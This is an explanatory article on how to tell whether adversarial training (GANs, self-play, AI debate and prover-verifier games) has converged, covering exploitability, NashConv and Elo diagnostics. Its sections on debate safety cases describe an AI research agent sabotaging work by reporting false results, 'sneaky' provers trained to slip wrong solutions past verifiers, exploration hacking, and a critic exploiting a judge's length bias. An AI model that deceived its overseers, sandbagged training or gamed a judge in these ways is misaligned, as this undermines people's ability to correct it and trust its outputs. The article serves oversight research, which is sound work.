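# How to tell whether adversarial training has converged: exploitability, cross-play and other diagnostics

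## Why the training curves of two competing models do not show whether they have settled

Adversarial training covers machine-learning methods in which two models compete and both learn from the outcome. Chess and Go programs have become strong by playing against copies of themselves. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train one model to produce images and another to tell them from real photographs. More recently, AI safety researchers have proposed training language models to argue with each other, or to convince a sceptical checker, so that a human or a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

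When a single model trains on a fixed objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, engineers can stop training once its error on fresh data no longer falls. A flat training curve doesn't show that two competing models have settled, because each model's score depends on the other, which is also changing. The scores can therefore stay the same while both models change a great deal.

### Policies, payoffs and equilibria

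In mathematics, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A language model's current weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what it writes and so define its policy. A policy can involve chance, in which case game theorists call it a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the safe policy is to pick each gesture at random with equal probability.

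In a zero-sum game the two payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a constant-sum game they add up to some other fixed number. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, train on a game of this kind at Google DeepMind. A judge model votes eight times on whether an answer is right, the answering model receives the fraction r of votes in its favour, and its critic receives 1 − r. Six votes out of eight give 0.75 and 0.25. Subtracting a half from both payoffs makes the game zero-sum, and the subtraction cannot change which policy a player does best with, so the equilibria stay where they were. (Both players also pay penalties for bad formatting and over-long critiques, so the sum is constant only when neither incurs one.)

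A best response is the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) restates John von Neumann's result that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a single value, the payoff that the first player can guarantee itself and that the second player can hold it to. There may be many equilibria, but they all give this payoff. A policy's exploitability is how far a best-responding opponent could push its payoff below that value.

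Nash's definition treats the players as choosing simultaneously. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first, anticipating that the other, the follower, will see the commitment and play a best response. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who must commit to a single gesture always loses, but one who can commit to a random mixture is at no disadvantage from going first. The order can matter much more when the players' interests partly overlap.

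### Debate and the prover-verifier game

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One model answers a question, a second attacks the answer, and a judge weaker than either picks a winner from the exchange. The hope is that a judge who could never check the whole answer can check the one point that decides the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. The reviewing model claims that a function returns a wrong value, the coding model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. The dispute then depends on which version of the library runs in production, which a human can look up without understanding the rest of the code. The paper models debate as a zero-sum game, and a set of debate rules succeeds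 if every equilibrium leads the answering model to answer almost all questions correctly. Kenton and colleagues train one set of weights to play both Alice (the answerer) and Bob (the critic), while the judge is a smaller model with fixed weights.

The prover-verifier game replaces the judge with a model that learns. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a large model (the prover) to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and a small one (the verifier) to score how likely each solution is to be correct. Training alternates between the two. The prover is instructed to be either "helpful", and rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or "sneaky", and rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The goals are completeness, meaning that the helpful prover solves every problem and the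 verifier accepts the solutions, and soundness, meaning that no prover of the same model family can get a wrong solution accepted. They prove that, if the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, both properties hold exactly when the game is at a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for a variant in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution to make it easy to check. Their completeness requires only that the verifier accept the rewritten solution when its answer is right, so the solver may sometimes fail.

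For both games, the theory therefore guarantees properties of the equilibria but does not guarantee that training will reach them. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that with neural networks as players, they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently, and they aim for an approximate local one.

### The smallest game that fails to settle

The difficulty appears even in a game where each player chooses one number. One player chooses x to minimize the payoff f(x, y) = xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0, because when either number is zero, changing the other doesn't affect the payoff. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) derive this game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* by simplifying a GAN until each network is a single multiplication.

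Suppose both players learn by gradient steps of size h, at the same moment. The slope of xy in the x direction is y, and in the y direction it is x. The descending player therefore moves to x − hy and the ascending player to y + hx. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = x² − 2hxy + h²y² + y² + 2hxy + h²x² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

The two terms in 2hxy cancel, leaving the old squared distance times 1 + h². Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²), which is greater than 1 for every step size, so a smaller h slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

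The payoff gives little sign that the players are moving away from the equilibrium. With h = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, y = 0, the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and finishes the first lap 37% further away than it began. During that lap the payoff peaks at about +0.54, falls to −0.63, climbs to +0.74 and falls to −0.86. Its average is about −0.03, close to the equilibrium payoff of exactly 0. Because this game has no noise, an engineer would notice the widening swings in the raw payoff. In a language-model run, the payoff also varies with the choice of questions and the judge's randomness, so people normally plot a smoothed curve. Kim and Lee plot moving averages in which each new step has a weight of 2%. The same smoothing would shrink the swings in the xy game to about a tenth of their size, and the curve would stay close to the equilibrium payoff while the players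 moved steadily away from the equilibrium.

Gidel and colleagues show that if y's update uses the new x, the pair keeps circling at a bounded distance from the equilibrium without converging. If both players instead take a trial step and then update using the slopes at that point, the squared distance shrinks by the factor 1 − h² + h⁴ at each step (for h below 1), so the players do converge, at least in games of this simple form.

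Other zero-sum games behave like the xy game. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of standard learning rules, if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which every action has some probability, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, again and again. Their proof treats learning as continuous, with infinitely small steps. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) prove in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* that when two players with two actions each follow their gradients, their average payoffs always approach those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their policies circle forever. In these games, a long-run average payoff at the equilibrium level is therefore no evidence that the players have settled.

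The averaged policies often do converge. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that when two players take turns updating their policies in a game of the xy type, the average of their policies over T steps comes within a multiple of 1/T of equilibrium, measured by what both players could still gain by switching to best responses. The theorem assumes an equilibrium in the interior of the policy space. It is of limited help to someone training a language model, because they usually end up with the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) rather than an average. Playing the average policy would mean keeping many checkpoints and drawing one at random for each question.

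### Five states with the same curve

At any moment, a training run of two competing models is in one of five states, which differ in whether the policies are still changing and how much a better opponent could gain against them.

| State | What the policies do | What a better opponent could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Converged | They stay put, or change in ways that do not affect results | Almost nothing |
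| Still improving | They change and become harder to beat | Something, and less as training goes on |
| Cycling | They change and keep returning to earlier strategies | Something, with no lasting decline |
| Drifting | They change without returning to earlier strategies | About as much as before |
| Stalled | They hardly change | Something, which training fails to find |

Suppose each model wins half its games, week after week. Models that have converged in an evenly balanced game would produce this result, but so would models in any of the other four states.

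A model that plays a copy of itself in a symmetric game, such as rock-paper-scissors, always scores 50% on average. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) represents the result of a match as a function that changes sign when the players swap seats. This function must be zero, meaning an even result, when a player meets itself. A network with random weights therefore scores 50% against itself, as does a world champion.

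Two players who are still improving can look the same as two who have settled, because a match measures only the difference between them. In the simplest games, which Balduzzi and colleagues call transitive, each player has a rating and the result depends on one rating minus the other. If both ratings rise by 200 points, the difference stays the same. Kenton and colleagues give this as their reason for looking beyond the win rate in their debate run, since the win rate could be stable while both players were updating their strategies.

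Cycling needs a game in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A player that learns to beat its current opponent may then lose to one it used to beat. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes this does not happen, and they prove that, under mild conditions, every symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, wins and losses cancel, much as the positive and negative stretches of the xy payoff do. Language models can also cycle. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes self-play in which one model sets questions for another to solve, and the question-setter returns to the same kinds of question across iterations because the training method requires variety only within the current batch.

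Models can also drift, meaning that their strategies keep changing without repeating. For example, a critic might stop objecting to skipped steps and start objecting to ambiguous wording, then to notation, while the answering model adapts each time. The win rate stays at one half, yet a newly trained critic could attack the answers as easily as before. Some drift is harmless, because a game can have many equilibria. Two players that only move among them have effectively converged.

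A stalled run is the easiest to mistake for convergence. If both players in rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, every game is a draw and neither policy changes. Either player would win every game by switching to paper, but reinforcement learning strengthens only actions that the model tries, and neither player tries paper. With language models, the untried action might be a type of counterargument that the critic has almost no chance of writing.

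None of this depends on the equilibrium win rate being 50%. Debate is asymmetric by design, and with a perfect judge the answering model would win exactly as often as it was right, so the equilibrium win rate could be 75% or 90%. A win rate that moves sharply to one side does show that one role has the advantage. In early runs without a limit on critique length, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic win on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's bias toward long texts. But if length sways the judge enough, the critic may also win nearly always at that game's equilibrium, so the win rate doesn't show whether the run had converged.

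The same problem arises in the prover-verifier game. When the verifier rejects nearly everything the sneaky prover writes, either the verifier has become sound or the sneaky prover has stopped finding good attacks, and the acceptance rate doesn't show which.

### Why oversight depends on the answer

In most applications, one can test the final product instead of checking whether training converged. If a GAN draws good faces, it hardly matters whether its training reached an equilibrium. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can readily check, so the argument for trusting the model depends on training having reached an equilibrium.

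Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, spell that argument out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs, written mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, concerns a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The case rests on four claims:

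1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past a set limit.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The two models' policies are in equilibrium when neither model can raise its expected payoff, over all the debates it might face, by adopting a different policy. The models can argue well in a particular debate without meeting this condition.

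Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about training into three subclaims. One is that a suitable pair of models exists with realistic computing needs, which they would support with a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published theorems about the debate rules that Buhl and colleagues have in mind. The theorems require that the truth of a conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An early preprint defined this condition wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

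Another subclaim is that training has converged to a local equilibrium, meaning roughly that no small change would help either player. The evidence offered is diminishing returns from further training and a check that the outputs look roughly reasonable.

This is weak evidence. If "returns" means the reward the two models earn against each other, it can be flat in all five states, including the one in which both are still improving. Returns could instead be measured by accuracy on questions with known answers. A plateau there would make continued improvement less likely, but it would not rule out cycling, drift or stalling, and nobody needs debate to answer those questions. The check on outputs would catch a model that had collapsed into nonsense, but it would do little against plausible wrong answers, which are the reason for using debate.

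The remaining subclaim is that the local equilibrium is also approximately the global one, so that no other policy, however different from the current one, would do noticeably better. The paper acknowledges that it has little evidence for this. Algorithms can compute Stackelberg equilibria quickly in games small enough to write out as a table, but the paper calls this weak evidence because debate between language models is a much larger game. It treats exploration hacking as the main danger, though it describes that judgement as mostly a hunch. Exploration hacking is a deliberate form of stalling, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training will not reinforce them. The paper proposes ruling it out with "exploration guarantees", which nobody yet knows how to obtain. One of its early ideas is to freeze the answering model and continue training its critic.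 The paper also concedes that ordinary training may get stuck, and that it has no good evidence against this.

If training has not reached an equilibrium, the bound on errors no longer applies, because it covers only equilibria. In a cycling run, the error rate may depend on when the weights were saved. In a stalled run, the answering model may be giving wrong answers that its critic never learned to attack and that the reward does not penalize. The alignment team at UK AISI lists this gap among the open problems in its 2025 research agenda. Its theoretical guarantees concern equilibria, so it needs some reason to believe that a run that has stopped changing has reached one. The team expects this to take some understanding of what goes on inside the models, because the standard learning theory that could supply such a reason covers only convex problems, which exclude training neural networks.

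Kenton and colleagues trained models on mathematics, where they could mark the answers and so could see when accuracy peaked. On tasks without an answer key, a developer cannot choose the best checkpoint by its accuracy and has to rely on training to settle on a good policy and stay there.

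## Exploitability: the gain available to a perfect opponent

Exploitability measures how much a better opponent could gain, which differs across the five states of a training run. A value near zero means the run has converged, whatever its training curves look like. Researchers can compute it for games up to about the size of two-player poker with fixed bets, but not for debates in ordinary language.

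### One policy and its best response

Let f(x, y) be the average payoff when one player uses policy x and the other uses policy y. As in the xy game, the first player wants f to be low and the second wants it to be high. Let v be the value of the game, the payoff at any equilibrium. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define a policy's exploitability as how far it falls short of v against its worst possible opponent:

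exploitability of x = max f(x, y′) − v, taking the maximum over every policy y′

exploitability of y = v − min f(x′, y), taking the minimum over every policy x′

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. A win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per round. Always playing rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. A mixture of gestures earns a weighted average of these three numbers, so no strategy does better than always playing paper. The value of the game is 0, so the policy's exploitability is 0.3.

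Exploitability ranges from 0, for a player who chooses uniformly at random, to 1, for a player who always makes the same gesture. The best response here is to always play paper, which has an exploitability of 1. A learner that switches to the best response each time is therefore easier to beat than the opponent it just learned to beat.

### Two policies at once

Adversarial training produces a pair of policies, so researchers also want one number for the pair. NashConv adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

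NashConv(x, y) = [f(x, y) − min f(x′, y)] + [max f(x, y′) − f(x, y)]

The current payoff f(x, y) appears once with each sign and cancels, leaving the duality gap, max f(x, y′) − min f(x′, y). *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) adopted this gap as a convergence measure for image generators. In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv therefore equals the duality gap. It also equals the sum of the exploitabilities of x and y, because v cancels too.

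Neither bracket can be negative, since a player can always keep its current policy for a gain of zero. The sum is therefore zero exactly when both brackets are zero, which means the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

Because v cancels, we can compute the sum of the two players' gains without knowing it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is useful because finding v is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy. It helps with debate, where nobody knows the equilibrium win rate in advance. In the debate game of Kenton and colleagues, the two payoffs add up to 1 when neither player incurs a penalty. Suppose the best possible answerer would average 0.8 against the current critic, and the best possible critic would average 0.4 against the current answerer. The formula in *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games,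 subtracts the constant total, so NashConv is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. Penalties for formatting and length break the cancellation, so we would then have to measure each player's gain separately.

Published figures need care, because the word "exploitability" has at least three meanings for a pair. In *OpenSpiel* it is half of NashConv, and Johanson and colleagues also halve the sum. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use the word for the whole sum, as does *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), it is the larger of the two players' exploitabilities. The same rock-paper-scissors players get different scores:

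| Meaning of "exploitability" for a pair | Both players use (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | One uses it, the other plays uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sum | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Half the sum | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Larger of the two | 0.3 | 0.3 |

From here on, exploitability refers to one policy, and NashConv or duality gap refers to the sum for a pair. Published figures that are half this sum are labeled as such.

### Why a cycling pair keeps a positive gap

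A rock-paper-scissors player might learn to always play rock, then always paper, then always scissors, and then repeat the cycle. Every checkpoint has an exploitability of 1, but a player that picks one of the three checkpoints at random each round has an exploitability of 0.

The xy game shows the same thing with gradual changes. Both numbers must stay between −1 and 1, since otherwise a best response could win an unlimited amount. The best reply to x then earns |x| and the best reply to y holds the payoff to −|y|, so the duality gap is |x| + |y|. With infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. At a distance of 0.5, the gap moves between 0.5 and about 0.71. But the average position over a full lap is exactly x = 0, y = 0, where the gap is zero. If training stops partway through a lap, the unfinished part counts for less the longer the run has lasted.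 After 16 laps, the gap of the averaged policies is below 0.014.

Probabilistic policies can also circle an equilibrium forever while their averages converge. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) describes this for a standard model from evolutionary biology. But Fiez and Sim (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, show that if the payoffs change on a repeating schedule, the averages may fail to converge even when the equilibrium stays fixed. A training run that rotates through question types might have this problem.

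Repeatedly measuring the gap of the current checkpoints shows whether a run has converged or is still improving, but telling cycling, drifting and stalling apart requires comparing the policies themselves.

### Walking the game tree

To compute exploitability exactly, a program has to find a best response. Freezing one player's policy leaves a problem with a single decision-maker, because the frozen player's moves become chance events with known probabilities. Researchers represent the game as a tree, where each branching point is a position and each branch is a move or a chance event such as a deal of cards.

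The program weights the payoff at each ending by the probability that chance and the frozen policy make the moves leading to it. It then works back toward the start, adding up the branch values where chance or the frozen player moves and keeping the highest where the best responder moves. The value at the start is the best response's expected payoff.

In a game with hidden information, a player has to act the same way in all positions it can't tell apart. In poker, these are positions that differ only in the opponent's cards. Such a group of positions is called an information set. Rock-paper-scissors can be written as a tree in which one player picks a gesture in secret and the other then replies. The replying player has three possible positions but only one information set. A program that treated the three positions separately would pick the winning reply to each gesture and compute an exploitability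 of 1 for every policy, including the uniform one.

The program visits each position once, so its work grows with the number of positions, which can be very large. D'Amico-Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Easy as ABCs* that the work of a related algorithm can grow as A^D in a game with A actions per move and D moves.

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size and number of bets, has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ positions. Johanson and colleagues calculated that a computer examining three billion of them per second would need ten years. They cut the job to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72, with four changes:

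- The program follows only what an outside observer could see, and handles all of a player's possible private hands together. They estimated that this made it about 110 times faster.
- It sorts the hands by strength, so that it doesn't have to compare every hand with every other. This made the evaluation of endings 7.7 times faster.
- It treats suits as interchangeable until the cards distinguish them, which makes the tree 21.5 times smaller.
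- It splits the remaining work into 24,570 independent parts that run in parallel.

The sorting of hands and the treatment of suits depend on particular features of poker. The other two changes would work in many games where players share some information.

Match scores are a poor guide to exploitability. Johanson and colleagues measured programs that had entered the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in thousandths of a big blind per game (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The least exploitable entry, Hyperborean.IRO, could lose 135 per game to a best response, while the competition's top-ranked program, Rockhopper, could lose 300. But Rockhopper beat Hyperborean.IRO by 3 when they played each other, with a margin of error of 2. These figures are averages over the two seats, or half the sum of the two. A program that folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional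 aims to win at least 50.

### How small a gap counts as solved

Training never brings exploitability to exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) bases its threshold on a human lifetime of play. Someone who used the perfect counter-strategy for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years would play about 61 million games. The result of one game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,320,000, or about 0.00064. To be 95% confident that the winnings were not luck, the player would need an average 1.64 standard deviations above zero, which is about 0.00105 big blinds per game. The paper therefore calls the game essentially solved at an exploitability of one thousandth of a big blind per game.

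Their strategy reached an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths after 68.5 days on 200 machines, which amounted to 900 processor-core years of computing. It also gave bounds on the value of the game, v. A best response to each seat's strategy bounds v from one side, and the distance between the two bounds is the duality gap. Bowling and colleagues found that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths per game at equilibrium. This gap of 2.0 is about twice 0.986 because exploitability is half the sum of the two best-response gains.

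For other purposes, the threshold can depend on the effect being measured. *StratFormer* (2026), which studies how to exploit weak poker players, uses a reference strategy with an exploitability below one millionth, compared with 0.15 for the most careful opponent in the study.

The lifetime calculation also applies to debate. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and n debates can reveal a gain of about 0.82/√n. A gain of 0.005 would be hard to notice in 10,000 debates and easy to notice in a million. But this only tests whether anyone could detect the loss, whereas the safety case of Buhl and colleagues requires a limit on how often the system is wrong, and an undetected loss may be the harmful one. The payoff is also an average over questions, so a developer would want to know whether an exploitability of 0.01 means a slightly worse result on every question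 or a complete defeat on one question in a hundred.

### Comparing learning algorithms exactly

Until recently, most researchers could compute exact exploitability only in very small games, and relied on matches between programs for larger ones. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released fast code for computing it exactly in five larger games. One is a version of liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on a nine-cell board, in which the players can't see each other's moves. The largest game has 29 billion positions, and a calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

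They used these games to compare seven learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs and more than 345,000 processor hours. Three were general-purpose policy gradient methods, which make a move more likely after it has led to a good result. Researchers had tended to dismiss these methods because plain self-play can cycle. The other four included algorithms built on procedures that provably reach equilibrium in small games. None of the four outperformed the general-purpose methods, and most did clearly worse.

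Rudolph and colleagues think this happens because modern policy gradient methods typically limit the size of each update and reward the policy for staying somewhat random. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm with both features could bring the current policy, not just the average policy, close to equilibrium. This is encouraging for debate, because reinforcement learning for language models usually uses policy gradients too.

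The evidence is narrower than the number of runs suggests. Four of the five games resemble each other, and the researchers tested only one algorithm from each of the rival families. They also stopped each run at 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested exploitability would have kept falling for every algorithm. The comparison therefore shows which methods had the lowest exploitability at that point, not whether any had converged.

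Rudolph and colleagues also played the trained programs against each other, and the results ranked them in much the same order as exploitability did. The two rankings agreed less well in the poker competition, probably because the leading poker entries were close in strength, while the gaps between Rudolph and colleagues' algorithms were large.

### When the verifier commits first

NashConv is symmetric between the two players, but in the prover-verifier game the verifier leads and the prover replies, so the verifier should be judged by how well it does against the prover's best reply. If the game is zero-sum and y is the verifier's policy, this worst-case value is the minimum of f(x′, y) over prover policies x′, which is one of the two terms in the duality gap. The other term, how well a different verifier would do against the current prover, is not needed. Grnarova and colleagues use the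 equivalent one-sided measure, which they call the minimax loss, to judge an image generator on its own.

The duality gap can be large even when the leader's worst-case value is as good as possible. Suppose the leader in rock-paper-scissors plays uniformly at random and the follower always plays rock. The leader could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the duality gap is 1, the same as if the leader always played rock against a uniform follower. But the uniform leader's worst-case value is 0, the best any leader can achieve. Similarly, when a sound verifier is paired with a poor prover, the pair is far from a Nash equilibrium even though nothing is wrong with the verifier.

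The verifier's exploitability is v, the best worst-case value any verifier could achieve, minus its own worst-case value. Although v is usually unknown, it is the same for every checkpoint, so two checkpoints' exploitabilities differ by the same amount as their worst-case values. A developer can therefore tell which checkpoint is more robust by comparing their worst-case values, without knowing v.

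Measuring exploitability in Kirchner and colleagues' game requires two best replies, because the prover can be sneaky or helpful. Suppose the verifier accepts 1% of the current sneaky prover's wrong solutions but would accept 12% from the best possible sneaky prover. The relevant figure for soundness is then 12%. A verifier that rejects everything would score a perfect 0%, so one also needs to know how often the verifier accepts correct solutions from the best possible helpful prover.

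### Why free text rules out an exact answer

An exact calculation of exploitability starts by listing what the policy would do in every situation. In *NashDreamer* (2026), for instance, a program queries the trained network at every information set before it computes the best responses. A language model would need a query for every possible transcript, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about 10²³⁴⁹ different texts of 500 tokens. Timbers and colleagues already consider exact calculation hopeless for no-limit hold'em, with about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go, with about 10¹⁷⁰.

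Both debaters can usually read the whole transcript, so hidden information is not the obstacle. If the critic writes last, its best response to a given answer is the critique that the judge scores highest. But the only way to learn a critique's score is to run the judge on it, and the shortcuts that worked for poker would save little. Debate has no private hands to process together, and similar critiques can't be treated as interchangeable, as suits can in poker, because changing one word can reverse the verdict.

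Searching over the weights of a network instead of over texts doesn't give an exact answer either. According to *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020), computing the exact duality gap between two networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Another option is to shrink the game, for example by letting debaters choose only from a fixed list of arguments, and solve the small version exactly. Poker researchers did the equivalent by grouping similar hands. Johanson and colleagues tracked two strategies trained in such simplified games. The strategies' exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose, while their exploitability in the simplified game kept falling. A debate policy could likewise converge on the list of arguments while becoming easier to attack with arguments that aren't on it.

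Exploitability also depends on which opponents are included. If opponents can produce any text, the best response to an answering model may be a string of nonsense that happens to confuse the judge. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where a strong program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. Counting only provers of the same model family, as Kirchner and colleagues do, makes exploitability more meaningful, although nobody can compute it exactly.

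A developer can find particular opponents, for example by training one against a frozen policy. Each opponent's average score is a lower limit on what a best response would earn, so if a critic averages 0.4 against an answering model, the best critic must average at least 0.4. Finding a strong opponent can prove that a run has not converged, but if every opponent tried fails, a better one may still exist.

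## Win rates against fixed reference opponents

In the most common check on adversarial training, developers freeze a few opponents, play each new checkpoint against them and plot the win rate. These reference opponents are used only for measurement, not for training. Because they never change, a lasting change in the win rate must come from the checkpoint, whereas in a training curve it could come from either player.

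### How the check works

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing itself and then beat the world champions. Throughout its ten months of training, the team played it against a pool of frozen agents of known skill and converted the results into a TrueSkill rating. A random agent has a rating of 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning roughly 80% of games.

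Researchers check language models in the same way. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) tests a trained model against a random player, a tree-search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A tie counts as half a win, and the players take turns going first.

Games with two different roles need separate reference opponents for each role. To test an answering model in debate, a developer needs frozen critics that can respond to its new answers. A verifier is simpler to test because it only scores finished text. The developer can store wrong solutions from earlier sneaky provers and have every new verifier score the same set.

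The number of games limits how small a difference in win rate the check can detect. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains badminton players in a physics simulation, uses 200 rallies per pairing. This gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points near a 50% win rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

### What it catches

Fixed reference opponents are good for detecting when a model has got worse. In *PillagerBench* (2025), a language-model agent played Minecraft team games against a copy of itself, and every five episodes the researchers tested it against built-in opponents. In one game, its average margin against them improved from −8 points to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In another, it fell from +3 to −5.2 after 20 episodes because the agent had specialized against its own style of play. Its results against its copy could not have shown this decline, since the copy got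 worse at the same rate.

An average over the pool can hide such losses. Suppose the references in rock-paper-scissors are three players who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. At any point, a learner that cycles through the three gestures beats one reference, draws with another and loses to the third, so its average score stays at 50%. Its score against each reference swings between 0% and 100%, so the developer can see the cycling by plotting the three scores separately.

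Another option is to plot the lowest score. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by a checkpoint's lowest win rate against any past version. In their experiments, agents trained by plain self-play reached a high Elo rating but forgot more than agents that also trained against past versions.

### What an Elo rating assumes

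Developers often combine results against many references into a single Elo rating, the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400)).

A lead of 200 Elo points means winning 76% of games, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected.

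Under this formula, odds multiply. If A beats B in 80% of games (odds of 4 to 1) and B beats C in 80%, then A must beat C in 94% (16 to 1). Real results may not fit this pattern even when the players have a clear order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. From the first two results, Elo would predict only 57% for the third.

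The formula does worse when the players form a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between rock and paper even though paper always wins. They also found a cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo using its value network won 70% of games against a version using its policy network. The policy version won every game against the program Zen, and Zen won 60% against the value version. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three, gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

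An Elo curve can climb steadily while training repeats the same strategies. Suppose a run cycles through three strategies, each of which beats the previous one in 80% of games, and the developer rates each checkpoint only against the one before it. Each checkpoint then gains 241 points. After three steps, the run is back at its original strategy with a rating about 720 points higher.

This is an extreme case of a theorem in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024), which proves that if the true win probabilities don't fit Elo's formula, the final ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. Playing every checkpoint against the same references equally often removes this problem, but the rating still depends on which references are in the pool. If eight of ten references play rock, one plays paper and one plays scissors, a checkpoint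 that always plays paper scores 85%. A pool of checkpoints saved at regular intervals can become lopsided in this way because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical once learning slows.

### From beating the references to being near equilibrium

In a symmetric game, the equilibrium win rate is 50%, so if a reference opponent wins 70% of its games against the checkpoint, the checkpoint's exploitability is at least 0.2. But if the checkpoint beats every reference, the results show only that its exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every policy.

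Concluding that the checkpoint is hard to beat requires assuming either that the game is transitive, so that beating the strongest reference means beating every weaker opponent, or that the pool contains the strategies that matter. Match results cannot confirm the second assumption, because they don't show which strategies are missing from the pool. As Balduzzi and colleagues noted in their 2019 work on self-play, someone who has seen rock and paper but not scissors would conclude that paper is better.

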